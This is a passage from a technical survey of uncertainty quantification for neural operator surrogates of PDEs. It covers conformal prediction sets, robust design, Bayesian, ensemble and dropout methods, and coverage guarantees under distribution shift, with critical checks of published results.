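Stent and Boullé state a general condition that covers both approaches. Suppose the score to be calibrated, s(a), is defined on the continuous domain and cannot be computed exactly. If a computable score σ(a) satisfies s(a) ≤ σ(a) for almost every input a, then calibrating on σ gives valid coverage for the continuous function. With probability at least 1 − α, the value of σ for a new input is at most the calibrated threshold, so s is at most that threshold too.

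For Patel and Tewari, σ is the truncated score plus B(a)N^(−2τ). Adding this margin before calibration gives the same set as adding it afterwards if B is the same for every input. For Millard and colleagues, σ is the weighted error divided by c₁. This σ is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error only for functions that satisfy the bilipschitz inequality. The condition only requires σ to be at least s, so coverage can be far above 1 − α when σ is much larger than s.

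Stent and Boullé do not construct such a score for their own band, which must contain the truth on 90% of the domain. Hölder continuity would provide one. Suppose the true field and the prediction both satisfy the Hölder condition with constants c and β, the error estimate E satisfies it with constant c_E, and no point of a grid cell is farther than r from its grid point. Then everywhere in cell j, the ratio of actual to estimated error is at most

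(|error at xⱼ| + 2c·rᵝ) / (E(xⱼ) − c_E·rᵝ),

as long as the denominator is positive. The score σ is the value that these bounds do not exceed on cells making up 90% of the area. It is at least as large as the continuous score, and the user can compute it from grid values.

If c = 1 and β = 1 on a one-dimensional grid with spacing 0.01, the numerator grows by 0.01. That is small compared with typical errors of 0.1 but ten times typical errors of 0.001, so an accurate surrogate needs a finer grid. This approach also works for permeability maps with jumps, because the pressure is still Hölder continuous there, although good values for the constants are hard to obtain. The prediction must also be one fixed continuous function, such as the spectral interpolation of the coarse output. Rerunning the network on each new grid gives a different function each time, and a bound for one does not apply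 to the others.

Stent and Boullé expect that such scores will depend on the problem and may give wide bands.

### Choosing a design against the worst function

Patel and Tewari build their sets in order to make decisions with them. Let J[w, u] be the cost of a design w when the true field is u. The usual approach puts the surrogate's prediction in place of u and picks the cheapest design. The robust approach picks the design whose cost is lowest against the worst function in the prediction set C(a),

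w* = the w that minimises the maximum of J[w, v] over all v in C(a).

Suppose that changing the field by a distance δ changes the cost of any design by at most Lδ. Let R = √(q̂ + B(a)N^(−2τ)) be the radius of the set. If the set contains the true field, every function in it is within 2R of the true field, so the worst-case cost of any design exceeds its true cost by at most 2LR. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, the robust design's worst-case cost, and hence its true cost, is at most 2LR above the cost of the best design for the true field.

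The usual design is also within 2LR of the best, so this bound doesn't show that the robust design is better. The usual design's cost is at most LR higher on the true field than on the prediction, and the best design's cost is at most LR higher on the prediction than on the true field. The robust design's advantage is that it has the lowest cost the user can guarantee in advance.

In practice, the search for the worst function covers only functions with frequencies up to N. It starts with few frequencies, finds the best design, and uses that design as the starting point for a search with more. The true field has higher frequencies, so it lies outside this set. The guarantee therefore requires adding L√B(a)/N^τ to the worst-case objective. The published bound, which says the worst-case objective is never below the best achievable one, omits this term.

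A simple example is placing collectors to gather as much as possible of a substance spread over an area. Let k_w(x) describe how strongly the collectors draw from point x. The amount collected is the integral of u·k_w, and over an L² ball of radius R its worst value is

(predicted amount) − R‖k_w‖.

A single collector has the same ‖k_w‖ wherever it is placed, so the robust and usual designs are the same, as Patel and Tewari also prove. Two collectors at the same spot double the norm, while two far apart raise it only by a factor of √2. The robust design therefore spreads the collectors out instead of clustering them around the predicted peak.

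Patel and Tewari compared the two designs for fields from the Poisson and heat equations, in 12 settings that varied in smoothness and number of frequencies. The robust design collected significantly more in seven settings. It collected less on average in two, both with the roughest fields. These results are more mixed than the "consistent, significant improvements" they describe.

### Telling quantum states apart

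Their main application is a problem from quantum cryptography. A sender transmits one of M quantum states through an optical fibre, and the receiver must choose the measurement that best tells the states apart. The fibre changes the states, and a surrogate predicts how. The best measurement depends on the eigenvalues of an M × M matrix that records how much the received states overlap. The researchers carry the uncertainty from the states to the matrix, and then to its eigenvalues, which together can change by no more than the matrix does.

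They measured performance by mutual information, which is how much the measurement reveals about the transmitted state. They tested 16 settings, combining two kinds of fibre, three or four states, two levels of smoothness and two numbers of frequencies, and averaged each over 30 test cases. The robust measurement had the highest average in all 16. Its advantage over the measurement designed for the prediction was statistically significant in 14 settings, but was below 2.5% in 13 of the 16. In the other three, all with three states and the larger number of frequencies, the advantage was 11% to 15%. The measurement designed for the prediction did unusually badly there, with a mutual information of 0.216 to 0.228, and the robust measurement brought it back to about 0.25.

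The theorem proves coverage for a matrix radius of √3·M·√(2Q + Q²), where Q is the padded threshold q̂ + B(a)N^(−2τ). Patel and Tewari found this radius too conservative and used Q itself, so the theorem does not apply to these experiments. For M = 3 and Q = 0.01, the proven radius is 0.74, which is 74 times the radius they used. The smaller set may work well as a tuning device, but it has no proven 90% coverage.

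The proven radius also requires the surrogate to be accurate on all M states at once. If each calibration case is a single state, 90% coverage per state guarantees only 60% coverage for four states together. Calibrating on groups of M states, with the largest error in each group as the score, would restore the 90% guarantee.

### When the optimiser chooses the input

In both applications, the design has no influence on the field. The user receives an input, runs the surrogate once, builds the set, and then optimises. The guarantee holds however much the user optimises, because whether the set contains the true field depends only on the input and the field. If it does, the cost bounds hold for every design at once.

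In shape optimisation, by contrast, the wing's shape is the surrogate's input, and the optimiser changes it repeatedly to lower the predicted drag. The final shape is not a draw from the calibration distribution, so it isn't exchangeable with the calibration cases. The search also favours shapes whose drag the surrogate underestimates.

Suppose 100 candidate shapes all have the same true drag, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An interval of ±1.64 around the prediction contains the true drag for 90% of shapes. The optimiser picks the shape with the lowest prediction, and the interval for that shape contains the true drag only if none of the 100 predictions is more than 1.64 too low. This has probability 0.95 to the power 100, or 0.6%.

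Patel and Tewari exclude this case and leave it to future work, although their introduction gives drag reduction for cars and aircraft as a motivation. If the candidates are few and fixed in advance, the Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee, though 100 candidates at α = 0.1 require at least 999 calibration functions. The correction does not apply to a search that generates new shapes from earlier predictions, because its candidates are not fixed in advance. The simplest safeguard is to run the numerical solver once on the final shape and use its result instead of the surrogate's prediction, which the search has made least trustworthy there.

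## Bayesian and ensemble methods on the same test problems

The methods so far return a set of functions. Bayesian and ensemble methods return a probability distribution over functions, usually as a mean with a covariance or as a collection of sampled fields. An engineer can use such samples to estimate the chance that a battery exceeds 60 degrees somewhere, or the average cost of a design. By contrast, if every function in a 90% prediction set stays below 60 degrees, the engineer can conclude only that the chance of exceeding that limit is at most 10%, not whether it is nearer 1% or 9%. The distribution is more informative, but the accuracy of its probabilities depends on the model that produced them.

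### What the probabilities refer to

*Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) separates two kinds of problem. In some, the true operator is random, so the same input can lead to many outputs, and a predictive distribution should match their frequencies. In others, each input has exactly one output, and the distribution expresses uncertainty from limited data or a misspecified model. Most of the test problems here are deterministic, so a 95% probability for a range of pressures describes the uncertainty that remains given the training data.

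A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and updates it with the training data. For a particular input, it gives a *credible* statement that the pressure lies in the band with probability 95%, given the prior, the network and the training data. Conformal prediction gives a *coverage* statement that the band contains the true pressure at least 95% of the time over repeated draws of calibration sets and new inputs. The credible statement needs no calibration data, but its 95% matches a real frequency only if the prior and the model are right. Conformal coverage holds for any model, but only as an average over inputs.

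Suppose half the inputs are easy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and half are hard, with standard deviation 3. The table compares four intervals with a target coverage of 95%, assuming a large calibration set for the conformal ones.

| Interval | Half-width, easy | Half-width, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible, correct standard deviations | 1.96 | 5.88 | 95% | 95% |
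| Credible, standard deviations half the true size | 0.98 | 2.94 | 67% | 67% |
| Conformal, constant width | 4.93 | 4.93 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Conformal, scaled by the halved standard deviations | 1.96 | 5.88 | 95% | 95% |

In the last row, calibration doubles every width and recovers the correct intervals because the model was wrong by the same factor everywhere. Calibration could not fully correct a model that halved the standard deviation for hard inputs only, because it multiplies every width by the same number. The calibrated half-widths would then be 3.30 on easy inputs and 4.95 on hard ones, with coverage of 99.9% and 90%.

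### From uncertain weights to a random function

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a covariance function specify it completely. *Approximate Bayesian Neural Operators* (2022) shows that for the simplest neural operator, with a single linear layer, Bayesian updating gives a Gaussian process with exact formulas. Deep networks have no such formulas, so the paper uses the Laplace approximation for them.

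The Laplace approximation treats the training loss as quadratic around its minimum at the trained weights. It then gives the weights a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's curvature. Suppose that, for a single weight, the data contribute a curvature of 99 and the prior contributes 1. The weight's variance is then 1/100, and its standard deviation is 0.1. If the data do not constrain the weight at all, only the prior's curvature remains, and the standard deviation is 1. Large networks have many weights that the data barely constrain, so the prior can determine much of the band's width.

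The next step turns uncertain weights into an uncertain output. Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes*, do this with a method they call LUNO. They replace the network by its linear approximation around the trained weights μ,

F(a, w)(x) ≈ F(a, μ)(x) + J(a, x)(w − μ),

where a is the input function, x is an output location, and J(a, x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. If the weights are normal with covariance Σ, the output is a Gaussian process. Its mean is the trained network's own prediction, and the covariance between the values at x₁ and x₂ is J(a, x₁) Σ J(a, x₂)ᵀ. For one weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 and derivatives of 2 and 3 at two points, the outputs there have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 and rise and fall together. With thousands of weights, the correlation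 between two points is usually only partial.

LUNO works on an already trained network and gives a covariance for any pair of output locations, on or off the training grid. If only the weights of the last Fourier layer are uncertain, one pass through the network is enough to sample whole functions. LUNO and the zonotope sets for Burgers' equation both describe, in different forms, how outputs at different locations vary together, which bands do not.

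The older alternative to LUNO is to draw random weights and run the full network with each draw. Magnani and colleagues compared the two methods on Burgers' equation, using the same Laplace covariance for both. The mean prediction from sampled weights had a root-mean-square error of 0.056, against 0.036 for LUNO. Sampling did worse because the network often predicts poorly when its weights move even a moderate distance from their trained values.

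### Dropout and deep ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures the spread of the outputs, so it doesn't need curvature. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty, which requires one full training run per network.

Magnani and colleagues compared LUNO with an ensemble of ten Fourier neural operators (FNOs) after training on only 25 simulated solutions of Burgers' equation. They measured the average squared ratio of the error to the predicted standard deviation, which is 1 for a well-calibrated method. The result was 1.02 for LUNO and 5.6 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's errors were typically about 2.4 times as large as its spread indicated.

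The ranking reversed in the second experiment. The models were trained on a substance carried and spread by a steady flow, then tested on data with features absent from training: a reversed flow in the centre, an added heat source and a heat sink. They were scored by negative log-likelihood, which penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted standard deviation as well as needlessly large standard deviations. Lower is better. The ensemble scored −5.3 on familiar data and −1.0 with all the new features, while LUNO scored −2.9 and 1.2. A third method, which adds noise to the input and measures how the prediction changes, scored −2.6 and 495.

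An ensemble of ten networks predicts ten functions, whose deviations from their mean span at most nine directions, however fine the grid. A normal distribution fitted to these functions has zero variance in every other direction, so it excludes errors there. The zonotope set had the same defect when it was built from too few calibration functions. An ellipsoid built from the ensemble's covariance would almost never contain the true function. A band is unaffected because it uses only the standard deviation at each point.

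### Training a network to predict a distribution

Neither dropout nor the Laplace approximation takes account of uncertainty during training. Bülte, Scholl and Kutyniok (2025), in *Probabilistic neural operators for functional uncertainty quantification*, train the network on it directly, with a loss that evaluates a whole distribution P against the true function u. The loss is the energy score,

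ES(P, u) = E‖X − u‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent samples from P. The first term is the average distance from the samples to the truth, and the second gives credit for spread.

Suppose the output is a single number, and compare a firm prediction of 2 with a distribution that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 4. If the truth is 2, the firm prediction scores 0 and the distribution scores 1. If the truth is 5, they score 3 and 2. Spread worsens the score when the central prediction is right and improves it when that prediction is far wrong. The researchers prove that for functions, too, the average score is lowest only when P is the true distribution of outputs, which makes the scoring rule *strictly proper*.

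The network has to produce samples, and two designs were tested. One outputs a mean and a standard deviation at each point and draws normal values from them, which takes a single pass. The other uses dropout, including random removal of frequencies inside the Fourier layers, and needs several passes. The table gives the percentage of points that fell inside the central 95% interval, averaged over test functions, with the interval's full width in brackets. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a chaotic model of flame fronts. The shallow-water equations here describe flow on a rotating sphere, predicted one hour ahead.

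| Problem | Energy score, dropout | Energy score, normal output | Ordinary dropout | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 98.1% (0.37) | 47.0% (0.12) | 51.9% (0.12) | 97.6% (0.57) |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 76.4% (3.09) | 94.0% (3.26) | 36.0% (0.60) | 39.6% (0.82) |
| Shallow water | 98.3% (0.90) | 2.7% (0.08) | 60.2% (0.26) | 91.0% (1.09) |

No method in the table keeps its coverage near 95% on every problem. The Laplace intervals covered 98% of points on Darcy flow but only 40% on the chaotic equation. Their coverage on the same Darcy data was 75% when Bülte and colleagues replaced the Fourier neural operator with a U-shaped neural operator. Ordinary dropout gave intervals that were too narrow on every problem.

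The energy-score networks did better overall, but coverage for the design with normal outputs ranged from 94% to below 3%. By the theorem, the true distribution minimises the *expected* score, whereas a network trained on finite data minimises the score on its training functions. One likely cause of the narrow intervals is that the network's errors are smaller on those functions than on new ones, so it learns too small a spread. UQNO, the Darcy method with a learned error estimate, avoids this by training its second network on separate functions. The Darcy networks were also trained on a 64 × 64 grid and tested on 128 × 128, which adds an error absent from the training data.

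### UQNO against uncalibrated baselines

Ma and colleagues compared UQNO with three of these methods. The table gives the average half-width of each method's band and the percentage of test functions for which the band contained the true function on a share 1 − γ of the domain. The target was 98% of functions.

| Method | Half-width, Darcy | Met γ = 0.02 | Met γ = 0.10 | Half-width, car | Met γ = 0.04 | Met γ = 0.12 |
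|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.00069 (preprint), 0.00108 (journal) | 99.4–99.5% | 100% | 0.123 | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00075 | 32.2% | 90.2% | 0.430 | 74.8% | 96.4% |
| Laplace | 0.0345 | 100% | 100% | 1.947 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| UQNO, strict γ | 0.00062 | 98.6% | – | 0.551 | 98.2% | – |
| UQNO, loose γ | 0.00045 | – | 99.8% | 0.400 | – | 100% |

Ma and colleagues report in their introduction that UQNO's bands on Darcy flow are 1.52 times tighter than dropout's. That ratio (0.00069/0.00045) is for the loose tolerance. At the strict tolerance, the UQNO and dropout widths in their preprint differ by only 11%. The journal version raises the dropout width to 0.00108 but still gives the ratio as 1.52. With the new width, the ratio is 1.7 at the strict tolerance and 2.4 at the loose one. The paper also reports a 76-fold advantage over Laplace, again at the loose tolerance,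 but the advantage is 56-fold at the strict one.

The baselines have the same width at both tolerances, so they were not calibrated to the target. Even an uncalibrated normal band would usually change with the tolerance, since covering 98% of points takes a band 41% wider than covering 90%. The comparison therefore mixes how well each method locates the error with whether anyone adjusted the band's overall size.

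In some cases, UQNO's band would still be narrower if the baselines were calibrated too. Calibration would multiply a baseline's band by a single factor, as it does UQNO's. On the Darcy problem, the deep ensemble's band is wider than UQNO's at both tolerances and still contains too few functions, so calibration would have to widen it further. The same is true of Laplace on the cars, and of the ensemble on the cars at the loose tolerance.

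It is unclear whether dropout would beat UQNO after calibration. On Darcy flow, its band more than met the requirement at the loose tolerance, so calibration would narrow it by an unknown amount. On the cars, dropout would need a wider band, but it would still beat UQNO at the strict tolerance if widening the band by a factor below 4.5 were enough.

All the car percentages are multiples of 1/111, so there were probably only 111 test cars. At the strict tolerance, UQNO missed the requirement on two cars and Laplace on six. Only UQNO met the target, and one more miss would have put it below, at 97.3%. That could easily have happened by chance, since a band with a true success rate of exactly 98% fails on three or more of 111 cars about 38% of the time.

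Ma and colleagues report about ten GPU-hours of training on Darcy flow for dropout and for the ensemble, two for UQNO and one for Laplace. Their dropout baseline combines ten separately trained networks, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo dropout uses one, so their training time for dropout may not apply to the ordinary method. This difference may also partly explain why their dropout band covered nearly everything on Darcy flow while Bülte and colleagues' covered half the points, though the two studies also used different data, grids and dropout rates.

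### Calibrating a band made from samples

For one-dimensional Darcy flow, Millard and colleagues sampled predictions from a dropout network and from a variational network, which they trained to produce random outputs. Each network's band ran from its lowest to its highest prediction at each point. Before calibration, both bands contained the true value at every test point, against a target of 90%.

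The width and coverage of such a band depend on how many samples the user draws, even when the samples come from exactly the right distribution. If the truth and m samples are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the truth lies outside the band at a given point only when it is the smallest or largest of the m + 1 values, so the band contains it with probability 1 − 2/(m + 1). This probability is 82% for 10 samples and 98% for 100. The researchers also tried bands based on the samples' standard deviation, which often covered too little.

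Calibration, which discards the samples outside the L² ball, lowered coverage to 92.0% of points for dropout and 88.1% for the variational network. Discarding samples can only narrow a band, so calibration helps when the samples spread too widely. It would further reduce the coverage of the dropout intervals of Bülte and colleagues, which already missed half the points.

The test on Poisson's equation used a network that outputs a low quantile, a central prediction and a high quantile. Its uncalibrated band contained 69.1% of points. Calibration then rescaled each limit until its relative distance from the central prediction, measured over the whole domain, equalled the conformal threshold. This can widen or narrow a band, and here it raised coverage to 91.1%. UQNO's calibration gave 91.0% on the same problem.

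The pointwise coverage figure is an experimental result, not a guarantee, because the threshold bounds only the overall size of the error function. For example, if the errors across a domain are normally distributed with mean zero and a root-mean-square size of 1, a band extending 1 unit above and below the prediction has the same overall size as the error but contains the true value at only about 68% of points.

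### Two networks that disagree

Unlike these comparisons, Wang and colleagues calibrated every method on the same data in the Navier–Stokes experiment that also compared constant-width and UQNO-style bands. Each method supplies a local scale at each of the 40,960 outputs for the same maximum score, so only the scale differs.

Their own scale is the disagreement between two FNOs. They trained both on all 800 training trajectories, one of them after adding noise equal to 5% of the outputs' standard deviation. They average the disagreement over 15 × 15 windows at each time step and raise the smallest values to a floor.

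The averaging matters most where the two predictions cross and their difference is close to zero. If the differences at three neighbouring points are 0.30, 0.001 and 0.25, and the error is 0.5 at all three, the ratio of error to difference at the middle point is 500. After averaging, the scale there is 0.18 and the ratio is 2.7. Near-crossings are common with 40,960 outputs. If the differences were independent and normal, the smallest would be tens of thousands of times smaller than a typical one. Under the same assumption, the lowest of 40,960 standard deviations, each estimated from 20 dropout passes, would still be about two-fifths of the true value.

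Wang and colleagues reshuffled the calibration and test trajectories 1,000 times. Every method's coverage of whole trajectories was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The table gives the average half-widths. Dropout uses 20 passes, and Laplace treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The UQNO-style method must split the 800 training trajectories between its two networks.

| Target coverage | Constant width | Two networks | Laplace | Dropout | UQNO-style |
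|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.91 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 6.88 | 8.03 |
| 92% | 3.99 | 3.43 | 4.14 | 7.17 | 9.87 |
| 94% | 4.08 | 3.60 | 4.26 | 7.67 | 12.6 |
| 96% | 4.19 | 3.79 | 4.40 | 8.53 | 16.8 |
| 98% | 4.35 | 4.17 | 4.56 | 10.3 | 27.2 |

The two-network band is the narrowest in every row. The paper emphasizes that, at the 98% target, it is 85% narrower than the UQNO band and 59% narrower than the dropout band. The constant-width band, which needs no uncertainty estimate, is a stronger baseline. The two-network band is 16% narrower than it at the 90% target and 4% narrower at 98%. The other three scales give wider bands than the constant-width one. At the 90% target, the dropout band is 76% wider and the Laplace band is 4% wider. Their spreads evidently do not match the pattern of the errors closely enough.

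Once the differences are smoothed, removing the floor only changes the half-width at a 96% target from 3.786 to 3.789. Smoothing does not appear in the descriptions of the dropout, Laplace and UQNO-style baselines, so the same averaging might narrow their bands as well.

### What the disagreement measures

Wang and colleagues interpret the difference between the two networks as sensitivity to small errors in the training data, such as those of the numerical solver. In linear regression with output noise of standard deviation s, adding fresh noise of the same size to the outputs and refitting shifts each prediction by a random amount. The variance of that shift equals the prediction's posterior variance under a flat prior, which favours no coefficient values in advance. The refitted linear model is therefore one draw from the posterior, and its difference from the first fit is a very rough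 estimate of the posterior spread.

Two neural networks can also disagree because training is random, and networks trained on identical data usually make different predictions. The runs in which Wang and colleagues retrained the second network could help to separate this effect from that of the added noise. The half-widths at a target of 96% showed no trend as the noise increased. They were 3.79, 3.25, 3.41, 3.51 and 3.27 with noise of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

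This does not rule out either explanation. In a linear model, doubling the noise doubles the disagreement everywhere, calibration halves the multiplier, and the band stays the same. If random training differences account for most of the disagreement, the amount of noise hardly matters. The missing control is a second network trained on the original data from a different random start, making a two-member deep ensemble. If this ensemble gave equally narrow bands, the noise would be unnecessary.

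The researchers call the range from 2% to 10% noise safe, but their results don't distinguish it from higher noise, since 20% noise gave the second-narrowest band of the five.

Disagreement between the networks also doesn't reveal errors that they share. Both FNOs keep only the 12 lowest frequencies in each direction inside their Fourier layers, so they may blur the same fine structures in the same way. Where this happens, the difference between them is small but the error is large. Larger ensembles have this weakness too. UQNO's error estimator is trained on actual errors, so it can learn where the predictor is consistently wrong, but it needs separate training functions.

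### Spreads as scales inside a score

Any spread that is positive everywhere can serve as the scale in a conformal score, whether it comes from a Gaussian process, dropout, an ensemble or a network trained with the energy score. Coverage holds even if the spread estimates the error poorly, provided the user chooses the prior, the dropout rate and any smoothing before calibration, using other data. Dropout masks can be random if they are drawn the same way for the calibration cases and the new case, because the scores are then still exchangeable.

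The score partly determines whether the spread narrows the band. With separate thresholds for each output, a weather model's own standard deviations narrowed the intervals, while a dropout spread for the wave equation gave about the same width as the plain absolute error. Under Wang and colleagues' maximum score, dropout and Laplace spreads widened the bands. No experiment here combines a Bayesian or ensemble spread with the spatial quantile, which may suit imperfect spreads better.

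Calibration chooses a multiplier that makes the band right at one level, such as 90%, but it does not make the rescaled distribution correct. Other levels need different multipliers unless the model has the right shape. Correlations between points, and any probability computed from the samples, still depend on the model. An engineer who cares about one quantity, such as the peak temperature, can avoid this by calibrating an interval for that quantity directly.

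A conformal method provides a set of functions but doesn't indicate which of them are more likely. Calibrating at several levels adds a little information. Wang and colleagues' constant band has a half-width of 3.91 at 90% and 4.35 at 98%, so the largest error exceeds 3.91 in about one trajectory in ten and 4.35 in about one in fifty. These frequencies are averages over all inputs and describe only the largest error, so they don't give the probability of a particular flow.

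Conformal calibration also uses up simulations, requiring at least 19 held-out functions at α = 0.05. Holding out 19 of the 25 solutions of Burgers' equation that Magnani and colleagues used for training would leave six. The Bayesian method could train on all 25, although the researchers still tuned its settings on a separate validation set.

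## Forecasting beyond the calibration period: the heat equation and drifting systems

Every guarantee so far requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. In a system that changes over time, this condition can fail even if the equation, surrogate and grid stay the same.

### Whole trajectories and later times

Suppose an engineer simulates 500 heated rods for one minute, each with its own random starting temperature. A new rod whose starting temperature comes from the same random generator is exchangeable with these 500. Its temperature after 30 seconds is exchangeable with theirs after 30 seconds, and so is its temperature over the whole minute, treated as one function. Prediction errors that grow during the minute don't invalidate the coverage guarantee, because the calibration errors grow in the same way.

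Heat conduction smooths the temperature along each rod, so the temperature profiles are smoother in the second minute than in the calibration period. Suppose a surrogate predicts a short step ahead, and the engineer calibrates it on pairs of states from the first minute. In the second minute its inputs come from a different distribution, and its errors may be larger or smaller than in the first.

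If the solver can run the 500 rods for a second minute, the engineer can recalibrate on that minute's output. Stiller and colleagues study cases where this is impossible. A laboratory may stop observing before the product goes into use, the climate may shift slowly, or a shock may suddenly change the system.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, when some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the distance is 0.04 if their means differ by 0.1 and 0.95 if they differ by 4.

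Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use this distance to bound the loss of coverage. For ordinary split conformal prediction, their result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

Here dᵢ compares the list of n + 1 scores with the list obtained by swapping the new case and calibration case i. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

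The prediction set misses when the new case's score lies above the conformal threshold of the full list of n + 1 scores. In any such list, at most a share α of the scores can be this extreme. Swapping the new case with case i moves its score to position i and changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. The probability that the new case's score is extreme is therefore at most the probability that the score in position i is extreme, plus dᵢ. Averaging over all n + 1 positions shows that the probability of a miss is at most α plus the average distance.

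If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is an independent draw from another, coverage falls by at most the distance between the two distributions, because only the new case has changed. Millard and colleagues state this bound for their function-space sets. It is simpler than the bound from the trading argument, which can be almost twice as large.

Barber and colleagues also let the user give each calibration case a fixed weight, with more weight on recent cases. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0005 in total variation at each time step. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows coverage to fall 50 percentage points below the target. If each case has 1% less weight than the one after it, the bound allows a drop of 10 points. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes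 and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the standard method covered 89.9%.

Such weights help only if some of the calibration data are recent. If all of them come from one earlier period, the user can only lower every weight equally. At α = 0.1 the band becomes infinite once the calibration cases hold less than 90% of the total weight, so lowering the weights can reduce the bound on the loss of coverage by at most a tenth while keeping the band finite.

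### Why two times of the heat equation share no functions

Stiller and colleagues prove that the distance can be 1 between times that are arbitrarily close. Their example is the heat equation on a rod of length 1 with its ends held at zero temperature. The starting temperature is a sum of waves sin(nπx) with independent normal coefficients that are typically smaller for larger n. By time t, heat conduction has multiplied the n-th coefficient by exp(−n²π²t).

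Over an interval of 0.001, the first wave shrinks by 1%, the tenth by 63%, and the thirtieth to about a seven-thousandth of its size. Anyone who could measure the thirtieth coefficient would know almost certainly which of the two times a solution came from, and the infinitely many faster waves together make the answer certain. We can divide each coefficient by its standard deviation at the earlier time, square the results and average them over more and more waves. The average tends to 1 for a solution at the earlier time, by the law of large numbers, and to 0 for a solution 0.001 later. The set of functions whose average tends to 1 therefore has probability 1 at the earlier time and probability 0 at the later one.

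Mathematicians call two such distributions mutually singular. The published proof uses the Feldman–Hájek theorem, under which two Gaussian distributions on a function space either assign probability zero to the same events or are mutually singular. To rule out the first case, Stiller and colleagues compare, for each distribution, the functions that can be added to every draw without making the new distribution singular to the old one. The wave coefficients of such a function must shrink fast enough compared with those of a typical draw. Because the typical coefficients are smaller at later times, some functions meet this condition at the earlier time but not at the later one, so the two distributions must be mutually singular.

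Distributions can be mutually singular even when their solutions look nearly the same. Multiplying every starting function by 1.01 also produces a distribution at distance 1 from the original, by the same averaging argument.

### A small drift on a fine grid

On a grid of p points the distance is below 1, but it can approach 1 quickly as the grid becomes finer. Stiller and colleagues calculate it exactly for the drift equation ∂u/∂t = c, in which every value rises at the same constant rate. If the starting values are independent normal numbers with standard deviation 1, trading a function from time t₁ with one from time t₂ gives the distance

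d = 2Φ(√(2p)·|c|·|t₁ − t₂| / 2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distance grows with p because each point gives independent evidence of the drift. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to see at one point, but in the average of 100 points it is as large as the noise.

When the grid values are correlated, an effective dimension wᵀΣ₀⁻¹w replaces p, where the vector w describes the shape of the drift over the grid and Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of the starting values. The table gives the distance for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. In the last two columns, every pair of grid values has a correlation of 0.5.

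| Grid points | Independent values | Correlated values, drift everywhere | Correlated values, drift on half the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

At α = 0.1 with independent values, the bound guarantees about 38% coverage on 100 points and no coverage on 1,024. The simpler bound, which compares single functions, uses distances of 0.38 on 100 points and 0.89 on 1,024, so it guarantees 52% and 1% coverage, respectively.

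The third column shows that a fine grid does no harm if the drift resembles the natural variation between functions. When all values tend to be high or low together, a slightly higher field is not unusual. A drift that affects only half of the points creates a step that the starting fields do not have, and more points make the step easier to detect. Stiller and colleagues find the same pattern for smooth random fields. As the grid is refined, the distance levels off below 1 for a constant drift and tends to 1 for a step. The exponential loss they emphasise therefore concerns rough fields, or drifts rougher than the fields.

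### Coverage can survive an empty bound

Stiller and colleagues describe exact guarantees in function space as impossible and write that standard conformal prediction fails there. Singularity does rule out a guarantee that holds for every surrogate, because if the functions at two times never overlap, a surrogate could be perfect on all the early ones and arbitrarily wrong on all the late ones. But this does not imply that coverage falls for any particular surrogate, since a lower bound of zero on coverage is compatible with actual coverage of 90% or 100%.

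Coverage depends on the data only through the scores. Barber and colleagues state their theorem for the scores. They add a version for raw data because it is easier to interpret, but warn that this version can be much looser. In one of their examples, a linear regression on time-dependent inputs, the distance between the score lists shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but the distance between the raw data lists does not. Stiller and colleagues quote the raw-data version.

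If a surrogate's error in the drift equation does not depend on the overall level of the field, its scores have the same distribution at all times. Coverage then stays at 90% however long the drift lasts, even though the raw-data distance tends to 1. This coverage may not hold for a trained network. When Stiller and colleagues tested the drift equation with a Fourier neural operator, the coverage of the unweighted methods fell steadily as the grid became finer.

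A change in the size of the errors is an intermediate case. Suppose the field values at 1,024 points are independent and normal, and their standard deviation grows by 10%. The distance between the distributions of the old and new fields is about 0.97, so the raw-data bound guarantees no coverage. If the surrogate's errors are also independent and normal and grow by 10%, a band calibrated for 90% coverage at a single point covers 86.5%. Coverage for a band calibrated to contain the whole function 90% of the time falls to about 66%. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the drop to zero that the bound allows.

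Errors can also shrink, in which case the band covers more than it needs to. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, one cannot know in advance whether errors will grow or shrink. For the ordinary heat equation they usually shrink, because the solutions become smoother.

An assumption about the surrogate can replace the one about distributions. Suppose a new trajectory's score rises by at most m between the calibration time and a later time. At the calibration time, the trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, so its score is at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − α. Its score at the later time is therefore at most q̂ + m with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the distributions at the two times are mutually singular, but the user needs a trustworthy value for m.

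### Weighting calibration cases by likelihood

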